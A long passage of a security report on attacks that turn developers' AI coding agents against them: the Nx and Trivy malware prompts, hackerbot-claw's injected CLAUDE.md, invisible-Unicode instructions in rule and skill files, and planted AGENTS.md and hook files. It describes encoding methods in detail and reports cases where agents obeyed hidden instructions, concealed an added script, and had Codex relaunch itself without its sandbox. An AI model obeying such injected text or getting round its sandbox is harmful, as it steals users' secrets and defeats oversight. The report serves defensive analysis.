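| Configuration and text files, with no reason given | 27 August, 00:17 | Never worked | Worked in 2 runs of 10; 587 files in one |
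| Configuration files, leaving out source code | 27 August, 00:37 | Rated at 50%, but found no files | Rated at 50%; 89 files |

Each percentage comes from a few runs on one machine. The file counts also measure the danger poorly, because the later prompts asked for ordinary text files as well as files likely to contain passwords.

The agent refused outright only the first prompt. Most of the other attempts failed because the agent searched only the empty folder where McCarty had started it, or could not write its list outside that folder. The later prompts no longer named the folders to search. An agent that took "the filesystem" to mean "this project" would search only the project folder, which probably explains why some victims' agents listed only Nx's own files.

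The attacker seems to have faced a trade-off. When a prompt named the valuable files, Claude could tell what it was for. A vaguer prompt got past the model more often, but it produced either very little or a huge list with few secrets in it. McCarty thinks the attacker was testing on live victims, since ten minutes with each agent would have exposed the third prompt's weakness.

In McCarty's tests, the second prompt's story about a security test worked on Claude every time, but Wiz found that it led to refusals on victims' machines. Those machines presumably had a mix of agent versions, models and settings, so Wiz's data are the better guide to what happened in August. McCarty's tests still show that a false claim of authority could work.

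### The harm after Nx

The Nx compromise is graded as confirmed harm, the highest grade of evidence. More than 2,000 working secrets appeared in public repositories. GitHub took the repositories down, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. From 28 August, attackers used leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories exposed this way, from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767.

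Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a case in which an employee opened a code editor that had the Nx Console extension installed, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. In less than 72 hours, an intruder used the token to obtain a more powerful account, then used the trust between the company's GitHub and AWS systems to become an AWS administrator. The intruder copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and published the company's internal code.

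The agent contributed little to the attack. Google Cloud reports only that the malware used the agent to "attempt" a search. The attackers got in with a token that the script's ordinary code had collected from GitHub's command-line tool. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has said elsewhere that the prompts helped locate and steal GitHub and npm tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the script, which took both kinds of token without using a model.

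### The Trivy extension

Six months later, someone tried an attack that relied far more on the agent. In February 2026, two altered versions (1.8.12 and 1.8.13) of the VS Code extension for Trivy, Aqua Security's widely used scanner, appeared on Open VSX under Aqua's name. They contained code that was absent from the extension's public repository, according to a summary of van der Zee and Burckhardt's analysis for Socket, *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*.

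When a user opened a project, the extension tried to start five agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Kiro. It ran them in the background with permission prompts turned off, skipped any that weren't installed, and then carried on with Trivy's normal work.

Cohen's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026), an analysis for the AI security company Pillar Security, describes both prompts. The one in version 1.8.12 was about 2,000 words long and was framed as a forensic investigation. The agent was to gather SSH keys, cloud credentials, access tokens and financial data and send them through every channel it could find, such as email, Slack and ticketing systems, on the pretext that the law required it. Many of those channels would have sent the data to the victim's own colleagues, so it isn't clear how the attacker planned to collect it. Version 1.8.13 had a shorter prompt and a clearer way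 to get the data out. The agent was to write its findings into a report and, if the user was logged in to GitHub's command-line tool, upload it to a new repository in the user's account.

The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), lists only version 1.8.12 as affected. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), published three weeks later, lists 1.8.11 and earlier as clean. Open VSX removed both altered versions on 28 February, according to VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*.

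Nobody has confirmed a theft through the Trivy extension. Researchers searched GitHub for public repositories with the name specified in the second prompt and found none. Cohen suggests that either nobody installed 1.8.13 in time or the data left through one of the channels in the earlier prompt. The Nx case suggests a third explanation, that agents received the prompt and refused or failed. Cohen rules this out too quickly by asserting that agents with permission prompts off carry out whatever they receive. Turning off permission prompts doesn't remove the model's training, and Claude refused the Nx prompts in that mode. Because no theft has been confirmed, the extension belongs in the second grade, planted in the wild.

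### hackerbot-claw and the stolen Trivy token

Most accounts trace the extension to hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account created on 20 February 2026 whose profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model. It searched public repositories for automatic jobs that ran strangers' code or text with the project's own permissions, the kind of mistake that had exposed Nx to attack. It hid a command in a branch name in one case and in a file name in another. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation, rated the threat as high.

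*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), another StepSecurity analysis, lists seven targets, including projects at Microsoft and DataDog. Sharma gives both "at least four" and "at least six" as the number that ran the attacker's code. Cohen regards the Microsoft case as unconfirmed. The attacker also took a token with write access to awesome-go, one of the most popular repositories on GitHub, but nobody has established whether the token was used.

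The attacker did the most damage to Trivy. They used a stolen access token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and, according to Cohen, obtain the credentials for publishing Aqua's extensions. Cohen says all of this happened within 45 minutes on the morning of 28 February.

The project's own logs cast doubt on that version. A blog post by Robert gives a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer built from GitHub's audit records. It shows that unauthorised use of the stolen token began at 12:01 UTC on 27 February, about fifteen hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request. Twelve hours before the token was first misused, another account, which GitHub has since deleted, had opened and closed a pull request. The mass deletion of releases came only on 1 March. The same operator may have used both accounts, or a second attacker may have stolen the token first. Until that is settled,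 hackerbot-claw is only a suspect in the extension attack.

The stolen credentials led to further harm, regardless of who took them. According to SecurityWeek, the maintainers confirmed that credentials from the first incident were used in a second attack in March, on Trivy itself and on two tools that run it in build systems. Aqua had replaced the credentials after the break-in, but not all at once, so an attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new ones. None of this harm came through a developer's agent.

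### The CLAUDE.md that Claude Code refused

Against one target, ambient-code/platform, hackerbot-claw used a different method. The project used Claude Code to review pull requests automatically. On 28 February, hackerbot-claw submitted a pull request that replaced the 109 lines of documentation in the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions for Claude to add a line to the project's README file, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

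This was prompt injection in the strict sense, because the attack depended entirely on whether the model followed the injected instructions. The project's configuration made matters worse by letting any GitHub user trigger a review, giving the job write access to the repository, and loading the pull request's version of CLAUDE.md instead of the project's own.

Claude refused and opened its review with a warning about the planted instructions. According to Cohen, detection took 82 seconds. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again with a milder version disguised as the project's review policy. Claude refused that too and recommended against merging. In its recorded reasoning, Claude identified the CLAUDE.md in its context as a malicious version from the pull request.

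The job also limited Claude to a few GitHub commands for reading pull requests and posting comments, so Claude could not have changed the README even if it had obeyed. But it could have posted the false approval, and only its refusal prevented that.

Two refusals by one model are encouraging but narrow evidence. The instructions asked for things no reviewer should do. Claude could also see from the list of changes that the pull request had just rewritten the file. An agent has no such clue when a developer opens a project that already contains a hostile CLAUDE.md.

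### Did the agent add anything?

Wiz thinks the attackers in the 2025 cases did not need the victims' coding agents. It says they could have generated the search code in advance, tested it and packed it into the malware. The code would then have worked the same way every time, with no risk of a model refusing and no record of the prompts at an AI company. Wiz suspects that the attackers used agents mainly for the novelty.

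The first prompt in the Nx attack listed folders, file names and a limit on depth, which made it close to a specification for a search program. When McCarty gave it to Gemini, the model carried it out by writing a command for `find`, a search tool that comes with every Mac and Linux machine. The attacker could have written that command directly and searched every victim's disk, including those of the half or more of victims who had no agent.

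The agent did not hide the attack either. A user reported the malware to the Nx team within two hours. StepSecurity's monitoring software flagged the connections to GitHub during installation and the request for the user's GitHub token when Kurmi ran one of the malicious versions under it. Ordinary code performed those steps, and they would have exposed the malware however discreetly an agent had searched the disk.

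The objection is weaker for the Trivy extension. Its first prompt left the agent to find out which accounts and services a developer was logged in to and how to send data out through them. Without an agent, a programmer would have to write separate code for each service and could not foresee them all. The agent could therefore do something that a file search can't, but there is no evidence that it did.

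SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a later case in which an intruder built a team of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions, and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents handled technical problems on their own. That intruder could choose the model and set it up in advance, whereas the Nx script had to use whatever each victim had installed.

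## Hidden Unicode characters in rule files

The CLAUDE.md that hackerbot-claw submitted was in plain English, so anyone who opened the pull request could read it. An attacker can hide such instructions by writing them in Unicode characters that are invisible on screen. Researchers demonstrated the method on rule files in March 2025, and attackers used it in May 2026 in a campaign called TrapDoor. No published evidence shows an agent obeying the TrapDoor files, and tests suggest that models rarely decode invisible text unless something prompts them to.

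### How text can be present but invisible

Unicode, the standard that computers use for the world's writing systems, gives every character a number. Capital R is 52 in hexadecimal, written U+0052. A text file stores these numbers, and a program displays the text by looking up a shape for each one. Some characters have no shape because they control how the program treats the characters around them. An editor applies them without drawing anything, but they stay in the file, and an agent that reads the file normally passes them to the model with the rest of the text.

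Four groups of these characters matter here:

| Characters | Ordinary use | Use in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Persian spelling, emoji made of several parts | Two of them can stand for 0 and 1 and spell a message in binary |
| Direction marks | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English | The screen shows text in a different order from the file |
| Tag block | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales | One invisible character stands for each letter |
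| Variation selectors | Choosing the colour or plain form of an emoji | Each one can stand for a byte of data |

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested models on two of these methods. The first uses the tag block, which contains an invisible counterpart of every ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark, always at the same distance from the original. The letter R, for example, is U+0052, and its invisible counterpart is U+E0052. In the second, the zero-width method, the attacker writes each character's number in binary, then replaces each 0 with a zero-width space and each 1 with a zero-width non-joiner. R is 01010010 in binary, so it becomes eight invisible characters, and a message of 12 characters becomes 96.

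The tag version is a simple substitution, so a model may have learned it from its training data much as it learned other alphabets. The binary version requires a calculation for every letter. A short program can do this easily, but a model without tools has to predict every digit correctly.

Direction marks are invisible characters that change the order in which words appear on screen, so a human reviewer and a model can read different sentences in the same file.

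### Finding the characters with a scan

A program can find hidden characters that a person can't see on screen. It reads the rule file one character at a time, compares each character's code with a list of invisible characters, and prints the code and position of every match. If someone had hidden the letter R in the tag block, the program would print U+E0052. Subtracting the fixed offset, 0xE0000, gives U+0052, the visible R.

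Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) includes a one-line search for hidden characters in rule files. It looks only for the four zero-width characters that the company reports in the TrapDoor files, so it would miss a message written in tag characters. It would also raise false alarms over Persian text, some emoji, and the invisible mark that some Windows programs put at the start of a file.

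Long runs of invisible characters are a better sign of a hidden instruction than single ones. Johann Rehberger built a scanner that gives a high rating to more than ten tag characters in a row, as he explains in *Scary Agent Skills* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The emoji for Scotland's flag uses six, while a hidden instruction would usually need several dozen.

### Pillar Security's Rules File Backdoor

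*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) describes the Rules File Backdoor, a proof of concept by the AI security company Pillar Security. The researchers put a rule file into a Cursor project. Its visible text gave harmless advice on writing HTML, while invisible characters carried further instructions. The researchers then asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page.

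The agent wrote the page and added a script tag that nobody had requested. A script tag makes each visitor's browser fetch and run code, in this case from a site the attacker controlled. The attacker could change that code at any time without touching the page, so everyone who later visited it was at risk.

The agent did not mention the script in its reply to the developer. The hidden instructions included an order not to mention it. They also presented the script as a security requirement to make the model more likely to add it. Pillar also published a video of the same attack in GitHub Copilot.

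These demonstrations showed that the attack could work in two popular products, but Karliner gives no success rate and does not name the models. The script tag was visible in the finished page, so a developer who read the code before accepting it could have noticed the unfamiliar address, but one who relied on the agent's summary would have missed it.

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025 and to GitHub on 12 March. Both companies held users responsible, and Cursor maintained this after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub's answer, that users should review Copilot's suggestions, is partly reasonable because the script was visible. Cursor's position is harder to defend because users can hardly be expected to check text that the editor doesn't display.

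On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. Pillar had found that the characters were also invisible on GitHub's pull request pages, so a maintainer could have read all the visible text in a hostile rule file and still approved it. Someone who copies a rule file from a forum into an editor won't see the warning.

One link title in the reference list of Karliner's article ends in invisible tag characters that spell out a request for evil emoji and a joke about getting hacked. The link leads to a page on Embrace The Red, so someone may have copied the hidden message along with the title. Invisible characters usually survive copying and pasting, which is also how many rule files spread.

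### Amazon Q and skill files

AWS treated hidden instructions as a fault in its own product in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (bulletin AWS-2025-019, 7 October 2025), which responds to a series of posts on Embrace The Red. If a user with an open chat session had Amazon Q work on a hostile file, the agent could run commands such as `find` and `grep` without asking for permission. These are search tools, but `find` can also start other programs. AWS said that invisible characters could obscure the commands in some cases.

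AWS fixed the problem with a permission prompt. It had released the prompt on 17 July, almost twelve weeks before the bulletin and on the same day that it unknowingly shipped the tampered Amazon Q extension. AWS does not mention any filter for the characters, so the model might still read a hidden instruction. But if the model then tried to run one of these commands, the command would appear on the user's screen, which removes the advantage of hiding the text. This protection is weak because users approve nearly all such prompts.

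In February 2026 Rehberger tried hidden characters in skill files. A skill is a folder of written instructions, such as how to review code for security, that an agent loads when a task needs them. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and other companies' agents now use it too. As with rule files, people download skills from strangers, and agents treat them as instructions.

Rehberger took a genuine skill on security practices from OpenAI's collection and added one passage written in invisible Unicode tag characters. When he invoked the skill in Claude Code, the agent printed a phrase he had chosen, then downloaded a script from his website and ran it. Claude Code was set to approve shell commands automatically, so no permission prompt appeared. The attack also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model.

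When Rehberger repeated the test on 10 February, about a week after Claude Code had followed the hidden instructions, it consistently detected the hidden characters and refused. He could not tell whether Anthropic had deliberately added a defence or the change was accidental. A day earlier, he had found no such protection for skills on the claude.ai website. Such results can become outdated within days, as a tool becomes more or less resistant to the attack.

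Rehberger also ran his scanner on OpenAI's skills and the public collection for OpenClaw, another AI agent. The scan found emoji and some test files for security scanners, but no hidden instructions.

### TrapDoor

TrapDoor, the first well-documented use of the method by attackers, came three months later as part of a large release of conventional malware. In May 2026 someone published 34 malicious packages in 384 versions, with 21 packages on npm, seven on PyPI and six on Crates.io, the Rust package registry. Socket discovered and named the campaign. The packages had names suggesting wallet checks, project set-up tools and utilities for working with language models.

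The version count measures how often the attacker republished the packages, not how many people installed them. Phoenix Security, which sells software for managing such risks, reports 335 npm versions in its summary, which would put the campaign's total below Socket's figure of 384. But its package-by-package list has 368 versions on npm, which add up to 384 with the ten on PyPI and six on Crates.io.

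Sources also give different start dates. The Hacker News (2026), relying on Socket, dates the earliest activity to 20:20 UTC on 22 May. Phoenix Security lists a first package on 19 May and ten more by 21 May, all with names related to cryptocurrency. A second wave on npm, for AI developers and general programming, began on 22 May, so Socket's date may be the start of that wave.

The npm packages ran their code through install scripts, the Python packages ran theirs when a program loaded them, and the Rust packages ran theirs while a developer was building a program. All of them stole data with ordinary code. The Rust packages, for example, looked for cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted what they found and uploaded it to GitHub.

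The program that planted the instructions came with only some of the npm packages. Socket found it in "several" packages, and Phoenix Security places it in the ten packages of the second wave. The program searched the computer for SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser data and wallets. It tested stolen AWS and GitHub credentials against the real services and tried to reach other computers over SSH. To preserve the attacker's access, it created scheduled tasks, changed shell settings, and added .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md files with hidden instructions, among other things.

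An agent following those instructions would run a "security scan" that actually collected the developer's secrets and sent them away. The program had already searched for the same kinds of secrets itself, so the agent could have added little at first. But the rule files might have outlasted the package, and they could have reached colleagues if the developer had committed them to a shared project.

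The attacker also tried to plant rule files in other people's projects through pull requests. Phoenix Security names six popular AI projects as targets: browser-use, LangChain, Langflow, LlamaIndex, MetaGPT and OpenHands. The pull request titles described the change as documentation about development standards. Each pull request pointed to a file on the attacker's website and contained the same marker as the malicious packages, which is good evidence that one operation was behind both. GitHub flagged the files as containing hidden or bidirectional text, using a warning it had introduced a year earlier.

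### What Socket saw and what it inferred

Socket could inspect the packages directly, so its account of their code is strong evidence. The pull requests and the rule files in them were also public. Socket infers from the pull requests that the attacker was probably testing whether hostile rule files could enter projects through normal contributions, for agents to read and apply later.

Neither Phoenix Security nor The Hacker News reports that any of the projects accepted a pull request or that any agent ran the false security scan. Cursor and Claude Code load rule files automatically, but the model must then decode the hidden text and follow it. Phoenix Security conflates these two steps when it writes that the hidden instructions "fire automatically" in both agents. The company also describes exploitation as confirmed without identifying a victim. On the published evidence, the TrapDoor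 rule files belong in the second grade, planted in the wild.

Hidden instructions of this kind seem to be rare, at least where anyone has looked. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) checked the README files (the introductory pages) of the two million most-starred GitHub repositories. They found invisible Unicode in 1,777 of them and decoded all of it by hand. Almost all of it had an innocent explanation, such as emoji, Persian spelling or stray characters from copying and pasting. A few files contained demonstrations by security testers.

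Only one README contained invisible instructions to agents. The agents were to praise a particular contributor's work, address the repository's author by an honorific, and keep the instructions secret. The two researchers, who work for the security company Radware, searched issues and pull requests only for HTML comments, another way of hiding text. They did not examine rule files, so their count doesn't measure how common hidden characters are in CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules.

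### Whether models can read the hidden text

Graves, an independent researcher, tested whether models decode and follow invisible instructions, a step that Phoenix Security skipped. The test used 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. A model that gave that answer had decoded the instruction and followed it. Graves ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and graded 8,308 responses. In some runs the model could execute Python code, and in some the system prompt contained a hint that either identified the invisible characters or explained in full how to decode them.

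With no hint and no Python, no model followed the hidden instruction in more than 1.1% of runs. With Python but no hint, models followed it in 0% to 11% of runs. The rates rose sharply when a model had both. Claude Opus 4 then followed instructions in tag characters every time and instructions in zero-width binary in 48% to 68% of runs. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions but almost none of those in tag characters.

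Those models could therefore read zero-width text, but they rarely did so unprompted. A coding agent can usually run code, so the tests with Python are the relevant ones. Graves treats the tests without hints as the realistic case for an attacker who controls only a document or a web page. But an attacker who writes a rule file can put the hint in the file, where the agent will treat it as an instruction. Pillar's rule text included an instruction to decode the hidden message and act on it, according to PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems. However, a hint in visible text may alert a human reviewer.

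Rehberger's skill file worked in Claude Code, although the published part of his hidden passage gave no decoding rules. He put his message in a file that the agent is meant to follow, while Graves hid the messages in trivia questions. Rehberger was also looking for a demonstration that worked, whereas Graves measured an average over many attempts. Rehberger notes that results vary a good deal with the model and that placing the instructions in several spots makes the attack more reliable.

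These results are harder to apply to TrapDoor. Phoenix Security lists four zero-width characters in the attacker's files but does not explain how they encoded the instructions, and Graves's method used only two. It is also unclear whether the visible part of the files contained a hint. If it didn't, most of the models that Graves tested would probably have ignored the hidden text. All five have since been replaced by newer models, which may be better at decoding the characters and also better at recognising them as an attack, as Claude Code was by 10 February.

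### GlassWorm

Invisible characters can also hide ordinary malware. In October 2025 Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious extensions, reported one such campaign, which it called GlassWorm. The attackers used leaked publishing tokens to put altered versions of extensions on Open VSX. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reports that seven extensions were affected on 17 October, with more than 10,700 downloads. Koi Security later listed 13 affected extensions on Open VSX and one in Microsoft's marketplace.

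The malware stole credentials for npm, GitHub and Open VSX, and looked for 49 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It also gave the attackers remote control of the computer and a way to route their own internet traffic through it, and none of this involved a language model.

Koi Security called GlassWorm a worm, meaning malware that spreads by itself. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs the Open VSX marketplace, disputes this in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). It accepts that the attackers could use stolen credentials to reach more extensions, but says the malware did not spread on its own. It also considers a widely reported count of 35,800 downloads too high, because bots and the attackers' efforts to make the extensions look popular inflated it. Neither organization is a neutral judge of the campaign's size, since Koi sells protection and the foundation has an interest in defending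 its marketplace.

GlassWorm's code was written in invisible characters called variation selectors, so a person reading the extension's source saw blank space where the code was. Computers don't execute variation selectors, so malware of this type also needs ordinary code that turns them back into a program and runs it. That decoder works the same way every time on any computer that runs the extension. In a rule file, the model has to decode the hidden message itself, and it may miss the message, decode it wrongly or refuse to act on it.

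## Plain-text instruction files and settings that run commands

Attackers often don't need to hide the instructions they put in a file, because nobody reads it. In October 2026 a security company reported finding an AGENTS.md file written in ordinary English on a customer's computer, where a coding agent had already begun to follow it. Other attackers planted settings files, which can make an editor or agent run a command as soon as a developer opens a project, without relying on a model to follow instructions.

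### The AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder

Forever Security sells software that monitors coding agents. In its *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026), the researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet describe how that software stopped an agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package, on a customer's machine. None of the package's code ran. Weizman and Samet traced the instruction to install the package to an AGENTS.md file in the user's Downloads folder. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* ("AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder hijacks agents"), the agent had started its session in that folder, so it loaded the file as standing instructions.

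The file was 13 KB long, or roughly 2,000 words, and looked like a set of engineering guidelines. A passage near the end presented the installation as tool setup needed before the user's task, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that models refuse a short request to install the package, but the length and dull tone of the full document make them more likely to comply with the same request.

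It also helped that the request was ordinary. Agents routinely install packages, and a model has little reason to refuse to install function-color unless it recognises the name. The first prompt in the Nx attack, by contrast, was an explicit request for wallets and private keys, and Claude refused it every time in one researcher's tests.

Forever Security says the campaign behind function-color went unnoticed for about two years. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, adds that the security firms Checkmarx and CloudSEK had documented it, and that it delivers malware to Windows computers. But the AGENTS.md ran the installation through a macOS job launcher, so the package might have done little on the machine the attacker wrote the file for. The attacker may have made a mistake, or reused an old package to test the method.

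In this case, an agent on a real user's machine read the planted text and started to carry it out, which puts the case in the third grade of evidence. It does not reach the fourth because the installation failed. The only account comes from a company that sells the product that blocked the attack, and the company has not named the customer. Among the other planted rule files, no published evidence shows an agent obeying the TrapDoor files with their hidden characters, and Claude refused the CLAUDE.md from hackerbot-claw.

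Nobody knows how the file got into the folder. Nor is it clear whether the attacker chose this customer or scattered copies widely.

### What Forever Security reproduced

Weizman and Samet suspected that the file came from a web page, because browsers save files to the Downloads folder and a page can choose a file's name and contents. They built a page that saved an AGENTS.md to that folder when a visitor clicked away from the page. The test showed that this route is possible, but not that the attacker used it.

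The download is less stealthy than their report suggests. According to David's summary of BleepingComputer's test of the page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a download notification, while Brave asked the user first. A user who noticed the file would probably still not worry about it. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file.

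Software already on the machine could also have written the rule file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a proof of concept in which a compromised code library checked whether it was running under Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. An attacker who can do this is already running code on the machine, so the rule file mainly lets them alter the developer's work in a way that appears to come from the agent.

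For the Codex test, Forever Security ran the attacker's own file in an isolated virtual machine. The attack went as follows:

1. The user opens Codex in the Downloads folder and gives it any task. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, but Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there.
2. Codex adds a tool server to its own settings. The command that is supposed to start this server installs function-color.
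3. Codex's sandbox, which restricts what its commands can reach, blocks the network connection that the installation needs.
4. Codex starts a second copy of itself with the sandbox and permission prompts turned off, and the installation goes ahead.

Accounts of the last step differ. David writes that the file told Codex to start the unrestricted copy. Cornelißen quotes Forever Security saying that the model itself wrote the option to turn off the protections. Both could be true if the file described the step in general terms and the model filled in the details.

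Codex's new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later session would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened, even after the AGENTS.md file was deleted.

Codex ran the payload in more than 90% of attempts. Most of the attempts used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The substitute makes little difference when testing whether Codex follows a long, dull rule file, but it could matter if some models recognise function-color as malware and would refuse to install it. Cornelißen notes that nobody has checked the figures independently.

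The attacker had not written anything for Claude Code, so Weizman and Samet wrote their own CLAUDE.md, inspired by the attacker's original. They found Claude much harder to fool, and the attack that eventually worked was quite different. In it, they asked the agent to make a small change to the project's settings, supposedly to use the company's internal gateway. The change redirected Claude Code's requests from Anthropic to the researchers' server.

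Each request carried the user's login token. The researchers tried a captured token on Anthropic's real service, which accepted them as the user. Their server could also reply in place of the model during the next session and send commands for Claude Code to run. Claude's training would then offer no protection, because Claude would not be writing the replies.

Reports disagree on what happened in "about half" of the tests of this variant. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* says that the researchers' commands ran in about half of them. Cornelißen says that Claude Code changed the settings in about half, and that commands ran within the same session in only about a fifth. Cornelißen's account is better supported, because Markovic quotes the researchers as saying that Claude "followed through on this about 50% of the time", where "this" is the settings change. On that reading,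 the 90% figure for Codex and the 50% figure for Claude Code measure different things, since the two tests used different files and asked for different actions.

### How many people work in the Downloads folder

The attack works only if someone starts an agent in the Downloads folder. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run an agent there, and that it has records of more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there.

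"Half of customers" is easy to misread as half of developers. The company's customers appear to be mostly businesses, and a business with a thousand programmers might count even if only one of them did it, once. The figure of 1,300 sessions would also be easier to interpret alongside the total number of sessions.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on the research, and Forever Security sees nothing for either company to patch. Both companies advise users to start agents in a project's own folder, but this doesn't fully protect Claude Code users. Cornelißen points out that Claude Code reads an AGENTS.md in the folder where it starts and in every folder above it, unless a CLAUDE.md is there instead. A developer who unpacks a project inside Downloads and starts Claude Code in the project's folder would still load a hostile AGENTS.md from Downloads, even with a personal CLAUDE.md in their Claude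 settings folder.

### JFrog's 42 repositories

A rule file in a public repository can reach everyone who copies the project. According to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026), JFrog reported in the last week of October 2026 that someone had seeded 42 repositories with malicious AGENTS.md files. JFrog sells software for managing and securing packages, and Workloft runs a coding agent on a schedule with nobody watching.

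Workloft's brief mention does not name the 42 repositories, describe the content of the instructions, or give any sign that an agent obeyed them. The repositories could be popular projects or empty ones that the attacker created. The case belongs in the second grade, planted in the wild, and even that grade relies on a second-hand summary.

In response, Workloft built a scanner for its own rule and settings files. The scanner looks for signs such as long encoded strings, commands that download and run a script, mentions of credentials near a command that sends data, and stock phrases from known prompt injections. It caught all ten hostile files that Workloft wrote to test it, and wrongly flagged 3 of the company's 116 real files (2.6%).

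The perfect score is weak evidence that the scanner works, because the same people wrote the scanner and the test files. Workloft acknowledges that a natural-language instruction with no encoded text or obvious command could get through. The Downloads file nearly fit that description, since most of it was harmless guidance and the hostile part concerned a routine package installation. A list of known malicious packages would catch function-color, as Forever Security's software did, but it would miss a malicious package that nobody had reported yet.

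### Instructions that a model reads and commands that a program runs

Instructions in an AGENTS.md file take effect only if the model acts on them. Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the online shop's rule file to run a set-up program before starting work. The model may overlook the instruction, refuse it or generate the command. If it generates the command, a permission prompt or classifier may still stop it from running.

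If the attacker instead puts the same command in the project's settings file, set to run when a session begins, the harness runs it directly, perhaps before the developer has typed anything. The model isn't involved, so it can't refuse to run the command.

Anthropic calls such commands hooks. Claude Code runs them at fixed points, such as when a session starts or the user submits a prompt. Tenable, a security company, mentions legitimate uses such as setting up a project's environment, loading credentials and checking that the right versions of tools are present. Developers want these jobs done the same way every time, which is a good reason not to leave them to a model.

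In its guidance, Google Cloud also distinguishes project files that trigger commands from files that instruct an agent. It warns that the first kind may run an attacker's code when a user merely opens a project, trusts a folder or starts a debugger.

An entry for a tool server can also run a command. If the server runs on the developer's own machine, the agent has to start it, so the entry includes a command for doing so. That command can do anything, even if the server offers no working tools. The attacker's file in the Downloads folder took advantage of this by using text to get the model to write an entry, whose command would then run in every later session without further input from a model.

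The main obstacle to a hostile settings file is the trust prompt, but it covers the whole project, and a developer who wants to work on the code has to accept it. Once the developer has trusted a folder, Claude Code runs the folder's session-start hooks without further confirmation, according to *Miasma Worm* (2026), a blog post based on SafeDep's research. Since version 2.1.0, it has also run them silently.

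### Miasma's agent settings

The Miasma worm, which spreads with stolen credentials, used both methods. It began publishing malicious npm packages on 3 June 2026. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes how it also pushed changes directly to GitHub repositories that day. A developer could run the malware by opening one of these projects, without installing any package.

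SafeDep examined a change to mantine-datatable, a code library for displaying tables. The change's title described a routine update and included a marker that tells automatic build systems to skip it. The change added six files. One was a program of about 4.3 MB, and the other five existed only to start it.

Forkast describes a similar change to durabletask, a project in Microsoft's Azure collection, which came from a contributor's compromised account. The attacker dated this one to 2020, so it would not stand out as recent in the project's history. It planted a 4.6 MB program for stealing credentials and four files to start it:

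| Planted file | When the program starts | Does a model have to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code settings | An agent session begins | No |
| Gemini CLI settings | An agent session begins | No |
| VS Code tasks | The folder opens | No |
| Cursor rule | The agent follows a rule that always applies | Yes |

The heading in *Miasma Worm* gives the number of these launch files as seven, but the change it then describes contained five. The higher number may combine files from several repositories. Either way, the design was one program with a separate trigger for each tool a developer might use.

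Only one of the four files, the one for Cursor, used prompt injection. According to SafeDep, Cursor had no equivalent of the session-start hook, so the attacker wrote a rule asking the agent to run the program. SafeDep calls this "prompt injection committed into the repository". Forkast and others describe all four files together as attacks on coding agents, but the other three ran the command directly and would have worked the same way if the agent had contained no language model.

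The launch files worked without hidden characters. The Claude Code and Gemini CLI files were byte-for-byte identical, and each contained one short command that ran a script from the project's folder. Many legitimate projects have a similar line, and the malicious code was in the script, so a reviewer or scanner that checked only the settings would have found nothing obviously wrong.

Often no one reviewed the changes. Fogel (2026), analyzing a later version called Hades for Pillar Security, explains that the worm could use a single stolen GitHub token to add the files to every repository the victim could change. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) describes two other campaigns, Gheist and Testmetest, that also relied on stolen developer credentials.

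Fogel writes that several of the commands run without a prompt when a session starts or a folder opens. *Miasma Worm* says the folder must be trusted first. Both can be true if the developer had trusted the folder before the worm changed it, since the saved trust decision would still apply. The worm made such cases more likely by altering established projects instead of luring developers to new ones.

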